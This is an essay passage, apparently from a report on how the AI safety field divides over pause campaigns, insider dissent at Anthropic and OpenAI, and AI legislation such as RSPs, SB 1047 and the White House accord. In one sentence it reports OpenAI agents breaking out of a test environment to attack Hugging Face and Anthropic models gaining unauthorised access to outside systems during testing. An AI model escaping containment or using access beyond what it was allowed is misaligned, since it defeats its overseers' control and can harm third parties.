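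People in the field disagreed about the hunger strike. In the forum discussion *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, one commenter argued that the strike would impress only people who already agreed and might encourage imitators, and reported the post to the moderators so that fewer people would see it. Another was unsure whether hunger strikes work, but thought effective altruists were far too quick to decide that they don't. Some critics shared the strikers' fears about AI and objected mainly that the strikers had not properly weighed the risk to their lives against the likely benefit.

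Protesters returned to Anthropic on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. More than 100 people demonstrated at its headquarters, and police arrested at least four, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Four days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike there. A second person joined the next day, and on Thanksgiving several others sat with Callender at a table of empty plates. The strike reached its tenth day on 2 December, according to Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026), which describes a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates express and their openness to drastic measures.

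Callender listed eight conditions and promised to end the hunger strike if any one was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). The main demand was that Anthropic stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports other demands, including that the company stop developing AI altogether, spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, or put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. Callender would also stop if something else became "a better marginal use of my time". Effective altruists commonly weigh their choices this way, so Callender seems to have kept some of the field's habits of thought while using tactics that much of the field rejects.

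Campaigners target Anthropic even though many people in the field consider it more careful than its rivals. In its filing to go public, the company said that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement. Campaigners regard such warnings as a reason for the company to stop. Felix De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that some people in AI safety still sort the companies into "good guys" and "bad guys", although all of them are in the same race. *The moral critic of the AI industry* recounts that Elmore called the researcher Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" after he explained at length why he was joining Anthropic despite thinking that such companies might destroy humanity's future.

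### Tactics or beliefs

All these groups think that advanced AI could cause human extinction and that companies should not be free to build it. They sometimes cooperate. PauseAI UK and ControlAI arranged a joint launch party for a book on the danger by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, which has also turned to advocacy. PauseAI and ControlAI both signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did trade unions and religious groups. Some of their quarrels still come from differences in belief, not only in tactics.

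The groups differ on how long a halt should last. PauseAI asks for a temporary pause and says most of its people consider themselves optimists about technology. Stop AI grew out of a "No AGI" hashtag, a rejection of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) with no end date. Stop AI is also hostile to the rest of the field. Transformer reports that a Stop AI protester went on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. Émile Torres, one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters, is one of the best-known critics of AI safety.

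PauseAI and PauseAI US disagree about how to criticise people who work at AI companies. In about September 2026, PauseAI's chief executive emailed supporters to withdraw its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. According to the email, quoted in the discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI criticises harmful actions but condemns attacks on character, which it considers contrary to nonviolence and likely to repel the people it hopes to persuade. Elmore holds that it is wrong to work for the companies or defend them. She has argued that polite criticism is too easy to ignore and that angry confrontation can be the first step in changing someone's mind.

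These positions rest on different expectations about how people respond to blame, and the commenters also disagreed about this. One had hesitated to join PauseAI in Britain because of Elmore's hostility. Some objected to her call for Nuremberg-style trials of AI company employees, while another replied that societies use trials instead of violence. Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties", but he did not endorse all of PauseAI's reasons. Several people who disliked Elmore's approach still thought it absurd to forbid judgements of character, since campaigners need to be able to say which company leaders have broken their word. One commenter sympathetic to Elmore thought it could be reasonable to work at an AI company if the job was almost entirely about safety.

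Few campaigners for a pause doubt that building superintelligent AI soon would be extremely dangerous. They disagree about politics, persuasion and moral responsibility, but much less visibly about the risk itself. Selection probably explains part of this agreement, as it may in the wider field.

### How dissenters leave

Stop AI's founders, Kirchner and Reichstadter, left PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in protest. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Stop AI says that it, too, removed both of them, during 2025. In November 2025 it announced that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had tried to stop him from buying weapons. It warned the authorities and the AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. The member, Kirchner, disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI gives no public reason for removing Reichstadter.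 Its demonstrators were outside Anthropic on the day he was arrested there a year later.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit outside this camp, also distanced itself from violent rhetoric. It hired the podcast host John Sherman as director of public engagement in 2025, but soon parted with him after learning that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk. Within months Sherman had started his own organisation to warn the public about extinction.

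Removing people who advocate violence or plan to break the law is not a sign of groupthink, because groups have good reasons to do so whatever those people's views. *You can't trust violence*, written by an advocate of reducing AI risk, argues that attacks would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. Still, after parting with a group, Sherman and the founders of Stop AI each set up a new one where their own approach was the norm, much as the splitting answer predicts. None of them lost their place for doubting that AI is dangerous or that a pause would help, so their cases don't show how the campaigners would treat a colleague who did.

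Elmore has moved away from the wider community where she was once an organiser. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that trying to convince effective altruists was no longer worth her time. She expects the movement, if it survives, to split into one wing that supports the AI industry and another, mostly advocates, that opposes it.

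## Safety researchers inside the frontier companies

Carlsmith, whom Elmore called a sellout, had spent almost seven years at the field's largest funder, then named Open Philanthropy and now Coefficient Giving. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the team he led there, which studied how soon powerful AI might arrive, how fast it might improve and how badly it might go. The team tried to explain its reasoning fully enough that a reader who distrusted the funder could say where it went wrong. At Anthropic, his job was to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. He showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, but spoke only for himself.

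### The case for staying inside

Many insiders would like the industry to slow down together. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described executives and researchers who thought no company could safely slow the race alone, and who wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. One was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A sympathetic forum commenter said Anthropic wanted somebody to stop it, provided they could stop everyone else too.

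Insiders also have to plan for the possibility that no agreement comes. That same week the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Without a pause, researchers would have to make models safe quickly, and those inside the companies would have the best access to the newest ones. A fairly responsible developer that stopped alone would leave the lead to less careful rivals and lose much of its influence over laws and industry practice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that a company can move its rivals towards safer practices only if it also competes with them.

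The case for staying in the race depends on rivals being clearly worse and on the company adding little to the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer that built superintelligence first would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one 20%. If the careful developer drops out, the risk is 20%. If it stays and has an even chance of getting there first, the risk falls to 15%. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, and this adds six percentage points to both developers' figures, the risk rises to 21% and the careful developer should have dropped out.

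The difficulty of the safety problem also matters. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry closely, argues that Anthropic looks good to people who think operational excellence and real concern for safety will be enough. If the problem is much harder than that, the outlook is grim whoever leads. Mowshowitz considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. If the careful developer's own risk were 19% rather than 10%, staying would cut the overall risk by only half a percentage point, and slightly more rushing would cancel the gain.

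### Pay and bargaining power

Outsiders suspect that employees accept this argument too readily. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for staff in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Employees who hold shares in their company may lose money if it slows down. Loyalty could also sway them. One forum critic predicted that well-meaning staff would adjust their own stories to justify whatever their company did, and that anyone too principled to do so would resign or lose their job.

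That prediction is hard to refute, because both staying and leaving would seem to confirm it. A well-paid employee's agreement with the company also doesn't show that the pay caused the agreement. Someone who joined Anthropic because they already accepted the case for working inside a frontier company might well still accept it at half the salary.

The scarcity that drives up pay also gives researchers power over their employers. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep the best people. Some researchers also have favourable vesting schedules, the timetables on which employees gain full ownership of their shares. Researchers whose shares vest sooner give up less money by resigning, so employers have to take their threats to leave more seriously.

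OpenAI is the main example. Researchers and other employees say they helped move the company from opposing regulation and pro-regulation candidates towards working with legislators in several states. It backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at a late stage, a California bill on independent auditing. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that the researchers had "neutered" the company, although a White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner.

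This account relies partly on employees' own view of their influence. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but told Curi that the company's policy positions ultimately depended on how fast its technology was advancing. Executives had other reasons to change course. Public hostility to AI had grown, safety incidents had drawn scrutiny, and a company that expects regulation has an interest in shaping it. Staff probably influenced the company, but they did not make its policy consistent. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in other states, including Massachusetts.

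Safety researchers may also have less bargaining power than these examples suggest. Curi attributes the leverage to specialists whom companies need to build better models, and a safety researcher's resignation may not delay the next model. The people with the most power to slow a company down could therefore be those who work on improving its models. The two best-known critics to leave Anthropic in 2026 both came from that group.

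### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

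In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon considered the companies' safety work too weak for the competitive pressure they faced, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He believed his colleagues saw the hazards clearly but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

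He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried about what it would do later, since a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought people at Anthropic sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead.

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Coxon offered this as a reason to believe him, because he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Shares can bias people in more than one direction, since a warning that a company's technology is powerful enough to end the world may also impress investors. Coxon still had an interest of this kind in OpenAI, where he owned shares.

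Several colleagues publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke up.

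Earlier resignations drew much less open support from inside the companies. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a warning in February 2026. paddo says senior colleagues kept quiet both times. Mowshowitz called the response to Coxon a preference cascade, a chain of people speaking up. PauseAI's leaders hope to start the same kind of chain among politicians.

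In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", though he had heard the same people express fear in private. If colleagues shared these fears with one another, they knew what the others thought, and the public had the wrong impression. This differs somewhat from the misjudged consensus that Schanck found. Such a group may still make poor decisions, but not because each member feels alone.

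Amodei, the chief executive, also said he agreed much more than he disagreed with Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned in protest. The day before, Amodei had published an essay in favour of pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development. The two agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether it was a reason to stop. Amodei wrote that pacing did not require companies to halt training or technical progress, whereas Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary.

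### Zarkesh's account of motivated reasoning

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. Zarkesh left about three months before *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), which gives as one reason that it was no longer clear the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Zarkesh grants that the company began with a sincere premise and hires people who want to do good, but argues that these good intentions made its choices harder to question.

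If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to use AI well, then keeping it ahead looks like a moral duty, and a compromise on safety becomes easier to defend when the alternative is to fall behind. Zarkesh says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a case the company needed before it would risk its position.

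The letter argues that Anthropic has a motive to keep thinking badly of its rivals, because it justifies its place at the frontier partly by saying that it cannot trust others to lead. Thinking better of OpenAI would weaken Anthropic's reason for moving fast. Zarkesh felt the same motive personally. People who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may do harm, and that possibility became harder to dismiss the more OpenAI's staff seemed to share Anthropic's concerns. Zarkesh recognised the full extent of this "motivated reasoning" only after leaving, and thinks shared biases are especially hard to see among intelligent, well-meaning colleagues.

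Some of this closely resembles Janis's symptoms, which include taking the group's morality for granted and stereotyping opponents. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter, adds that Zarkesh described the company's culture as a "hive mind" while still working there. Zarkesh now urges former colleagues to talk to people elsewhere in the industry, which would reduce what Janis called insulation.

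Zarkesh's account comes from one person, and someone who has resigned has a motive to think the decision was right. Zarkesh developed these views over three months of conversations with employees of other companies, AI safety people and journalists, who have their own biases. The account gets some support from the remark about paranoia that Coxon, another former employee, made more than two months earlier.

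Distrust of a rival can be justified even when people have a motive for it. Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety, has historical reasons to be wary of that company. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. The letter gives good reason to check the belief that rivals are worse, because much of the case for staying at a frontier company depends on it and the people best placed to check it want it to be true.

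Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation, letting outside evaluators work inside the company and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Some of these steps were recent and required large sacrifices. Motivated reasoning had not made the company unable to slow down.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three researchers. Its investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*,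 2026). The Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, but OpenAI did not confirm their names.

All three had often posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes some of their posts. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10%. Wang, responding to Coxon, said it was hard to overstate the danger of speeding towards recursive self-improvement. Less than three weeks before OpenAI dismissed him, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but "very happy" to be allowed to say so.

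The timing suggests that OpenAI may have punished them for speaking out, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would have treated a quieter employee the same way. Curi describes a wider group of researchers who were outspoken online and had repeatedly clashed with the company's strategy, yet OpenAI dismissed only three people. It also gave a specific reason that would justify dismissal at many companies. But a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

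Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may have drawn their own conclusions. Curi read them as a signal that OpenAI would tolerate only so much dissent. Outside evaluators need to know what is happening inside a company, but staff who saw three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with evaluators may now tell them less, even where the rules allow it.

### One camp or two

In August 2026 Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Days later, OpenAI paused some of its work after finding that its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that this reversed the companies' usual reputations. By early December Anthropic had announced its own slowdown, including a delay to its next large pretraining run. Because the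 difference between the companies changed within four months, it is weak evidence of what their staff believe.

Safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI state similar beliefs. Hubinger at Anthropic and Balesni at OpenAI gave almost the same estimate of extinction risk within two days of each other. Leaders of both companies favour pacing, and employees of both signed a petition for it. People also move between the companies, as Coxon did. The safety researchers at the two companies belong to the same camp if a camp is defined by a shared strategy.

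Safety researchers inside the frontier companies seem less united about trust. Zarkesh cites OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies usually guard these figures because they show how fast the models are improving. Regulators or rivals could use them to set a common pace. Zarkesh saw the disclosure as an "olive branch", offered without a promise that competitors would do the same, and objected that Amodei had given it only one sentence in an essay.

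Anthropic could have reasons to be cautious about the offer. Zarkesh concedes that OpenAI may expect a limit based on perplexity to suit its own competitive position, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. But any agreement on pacing will leave room for judgement, and each company will have to trust the others to keep to its spirit. If staff at Anthropic discount whatever OpenAI offers because it comes from OpenAI, employer plays the same role as fixed identity in Weatherall and O'Connor's second model, and people who agree about the danger could fail to agree on a remedy.

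Most of this evidence concerns how people at Anthropic see OpenAI. Much less of it covers how people at OpenAI see Anthropic, and hardly any covers how safety staff at Google DeepMind see either company.

### Who stays and who leaves

Some employees have called for a slowdown without resigning. Curi reports that more than 1,000 staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed the petition for pacing. After Coxon resigned, two members of OpenAI's safety staff posted in a personal capacity that they also thought the labs should slow down, according to paddo. Hubinger shares Coxon's fears but has stayed at Anthropic.

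Curi's figure does not separate safety researchers from other staff, and people can support pacing without wanting training to stop. Even so, Hubinger, Marks and Benton have shown that safety researchers at Anthropic can say publicly that their employer has no adequate plan, or endorse someone who has just resigned in protest. The view that growth divided AI safety predicts more pressure than this to conform or change camp.

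Far fewer current employees are on record as saying that their company should not exist, or that they are doing harm by working there. Coxon and Zarkesh gave their fullest criticism on leaving or afterwards. This is partly because few people want to keep a job they consider harmful. But when such critics leave, daily discussion loses the colleagues most likely to challenge the case for staying. Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic, which could mean that it tolerates dissent well or that few employees reach such a harsh conclusion.

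Axios listed OpenAI's heads of ethics and of safety systems among recent departures, along with Joshua Achiam, who once led its work on mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams. The list does not give each person's reason for leaving. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work in August. If he is right, the threat of resignations changed OpenAI's conduct and kept some critics at the company.

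In nearly all the public dissent, employees say that AI is more dangerous than their company admits, or that the company should move more slowly. No comparable group of safety staff has publicly argued that the risk of extinction is exaggerated. Selection may again be the reason, or staff who think so may keep quiet among colleagues who take the danger for granted. The copying answer predicts this pattern, in which people argue about tactics but rarely challenge the basic premise.

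Anthropic has given some of its staff a role like that of Janis's devil's advocate. One of the core duties of its Alignment Stress-Testing team is to find places where the company may be making a mistake about safety. A member of the team once asked forum users what Anthropic should do differently and promised to read every reply. The team member added that people were welcome to answer that the company should shut down, but that this was a familiar answer and would not be very useful.

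## Governance specialists

Many insiders at the frontier companies want someone else to slow everyone down, and governance specialists work on the rules that could do it. Some work at institutes such as GovAI, which studies how governments and companies could manage advanced AI. Lawyers at LawAI look for gaps in draft bills. Advocacy groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobby for laws, while other specialists advise officials, write technical standards or test models for government institutes. Much of the work concerns details, such as who may audit a model, who pays the auditor and how quickly the auditor must report a danger.

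Governance was a minor part of the field until governments began to need specialists in it. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the open letter of March 2023 made AI a political issue. Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and set up an institute to test models. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and American states started drafting bills. These efforts created jobs inside government, and outside groups hired people to influence policy. By 2025, non-technical work, most of it governance and advocacy, made up nearly half of McAleese's count.

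### The case for partial measures

An official who would refuse to halt AI development may still agree to make companies report accidents. Under that rule, companies have to keep records, and staff at a government office receive the reports and learn to interpret them. A later pause would need the same staff and records, because a government has to know about a training run to stop it. A modest law could therefore do some good immediately and make a stronger one easier to enforce.

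Modest rules also attract more allies. In a September 2023 forum debate about pausing AI, one contributor argued that most people can accept the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous system, so the dispute is about which systems count. A rule that takes effect only at a set level of danger doesn't require any company to give up something it is already doing. The contributor had also heard that good regulation often begins as company practice that governments later make compulsory, but admitted that the evidence was anecdotal.

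Much depends on whether a weak law makes a strong one more or less likely. Suppose a strong law would halve the risk of catastrophe and has a 30% chance of passing eventually, while a weak law would cut the risk by a tenth. Without the weak law, the expected cut in risk is 15%. If the weak law passes and the strong one's chances stay the same, the expected cut rises to 22%. But legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem and move on. If the weak law reduces the strong one's chances from 30% to below 12.5%, passing the weak law does more harm than good.

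Governance specialists have argued about this for years, most often over whether voluntary promises by companies lead to binding law or replace it.

### Responsible scaling policies

In 2023 the nonprofit evaluator ARC Evals, since renamed METR, encouraged companies to adopt responsible scaling policies (RSPs), which are promises to add safeguards or stop when models reach set levels of capability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy matched each capability level with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

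Supporters saw this as a conditional pause and thought it better than an immediate one. One contributor to the September 2023 debate argued that a later pause would let safety researchers study more powerful models, and that it might last longer because clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to stop. Another participant replied that political agreements take years to negotiate and climate treaties a decade or more, so governments that waited for the warning signs would start far too late.

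The contributor wanted regulators to impose the condition. Under an RSP, the company chose the thresholds, ran most of the tests and could rewrite the policy. Critics feared that governments would accept such promises as a reason not to legislate. Some supporters had hoped that RSPs would encourage legislation. One of them wrote in 2023 that RSPs could create wide agreement on pausing under certain conditions, and explained in 2026 that this agreement was meant to lead to regulation, not a voluntary pause.

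The supporters were partly right, since GovAI reports that company frameworks became a foundation for the EU AI Act and for state laws in California and New York. But lawmakers mainly borrowed the practice of writing and publishing a framework. California's law, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but largely lets them decide what level of danger would make them stop.

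### California's SB 1047

That law was California's second attempt. In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill.

Most of the AI industry opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, although more than 100 current and former employees of frontier companies signed a letter in favour. In July 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to focus on holding developers responsible for catastrophes they caused, instead of letting the state enforce particular precautions in advance. Wiener accepted some of this, dropping a proposed new regulator and limiting the attorney general's power to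 sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that the company was not certain of this.

Someone who thinks partial measures build capacity would see these amendments as a reasonable compromise to get a law passed, but anyone who expects a catastrophe to be irreversible would say they removed the most important part of the bill, because a lawsuit afterwards would come too late. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway in September 2024, because it judged models by their size and cost rather than by whether people used them in risky settings.

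A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires developers to publish frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but doesn't require outside audits. Governance specialists can cite this as a defeat that led to a partial success. The fight over SB 1047 may have prepared legislators for SB 53, or Newsom may simply have been willing to sign a bill with fewer requirements.

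### State laws and the White House accord

New York adopted its own frontier-AI law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois had followed by September 2026. That month the three states' lead sponsors issued a joint statement, which suggests that passing the laws had created a group of lawmakers who knew the subject and one another. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework at once and let third parties verify it, rather than asking for another law. The sponsors were among the country's most successful advocates of binding rules, but they had decided that they also needed a voluntary agreement because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They did not regard the agreement as a replacement for government action.

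Federal policy was mostly voluntary too. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems. The government kept the framework confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish it. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord asks companies to set up four layers of checks, including scrutiny by their boards and by outside evaluators, and refers only vaguely to future laws.

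The accord revived the argument of 2023. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, credited the president's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety, and Basu writes that Sacks treated the matter as settled. If other officials agree with Sacks, the accord will make legislation less likely. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that the accord lets companies decide how much oversight they will have.

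In October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The expected harm had to be more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

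Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. The draft set no standards for the evaluators who would check models, and let the companies pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, subjects the state sponsors had spent years working on. In the made-up case above, the draft would be a weak law that directly reduces the chance of a strong one.

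Anthropic called the wording in its draft bill that would override state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because some ideas were too new to put into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people take a circulated bill as what its author is asking for. A negotiator who opens with a compromise will probably end up with less. But a company with few allies in the administration might reasonably think that an ambitious bill would fail.

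Six weeks after the leak, Amodei had moved closer to the critics. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that federal law require risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and strongly agrees. Public criticism from governance specialists may have helped change Anthropic's position, though Amodei's essay also responded to wider pressure on the company.

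### What became of the promise to stop

By then Anthropic had dropped its original promise to pause. It rewrote its RSP in February 2026 and, according to Firstpost, blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The current version is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, according to a page that Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 December.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally", because less careful rivals would then set the pace.

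Two conditional promises to delay remain. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
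| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a close race against a rival with poor safeguards, the situation people in the field worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so. OpenAI had moved in a similar direction in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

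Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no company's safety promises were worth anything. The change supports the critics of 2023, since Anthropic dropped the promise as competition made it harder to keep. But Anthropic's reason for dropping it is also an argument for binding law. Anthropic writes in the new policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge every frontier developer's case for safety.

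Anthropic still paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A company can evidently slow down without a binding promise, and investors may not always punish it. But it can also start again whenever it likes, which is why many governance specialists still want a law.

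### What members leave unsaid

Governance specialists who disagree about how strong a law should be can still work on the same bill. They also all need access to officials, who have little reason to meet people they consider unrealistic, and this need affects how specialists write. ARI's coalition letter opened by thanking the Trump administration for its efforts to advance AI safely, and described the signatories as advocates for American innovation. A letter to a president is bound to be polite, so it is weak evidence of what the signatories privately wanted.

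In the 2023 forum debates, the contributor who preferred a conditional pause also considered a permanent worldwide halt, with one closely monitored government project as the only exception. The contributor tentatively ranked this among the best outcomes but set it aside, believing there was widespread consensus that it was unrealistic. An official who read only the final recommendation would not have known that its author might have preferred something much stronger.

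Another exchange that year was about whether specialists should tell officials such things. A supporter of RSPs agreed that a sufficiently good pause would solve the problem but did not want to proclaim it, arguing that movements harm themselves when they make experts endorse the most extreme policy as a test of purity. The critic replied that specialists could say a pause would work without endorsing it as a practical proposal, and could add that they thought another policy more likely to succeed. If every RSP and draft regulation failed to mention that a pause would work, the critic argued, influential people would never learn that many experts considered it the ideal solution.

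The critic also distinguished between opposing a pause because it is unlikely to happen and opposing it because it would do harm. Amodei makes both claims, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so readers know where he stands. A specialist who mentions only feasibility leaves officials to guess whether they also think a pause would be harmful. If many specialists do this, officials may think that experts reject a pause on its merits, and specialists may mistake their colleagues' silence for disagreement. Specialists who were only trying to be practical could then cause both groups to misjudge what experts believe.

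However, these exchanges took place in public, so the camp did not suppress the subject among its own members. Encode and LawAI were also willing to criticise Anthropic, even though it is a powerful potential ally. Some organisations work in both governance and campaigning. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, publicised Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down, in its newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The pressure seems to come more from guesses about what officials will tolerate than from colleagues.

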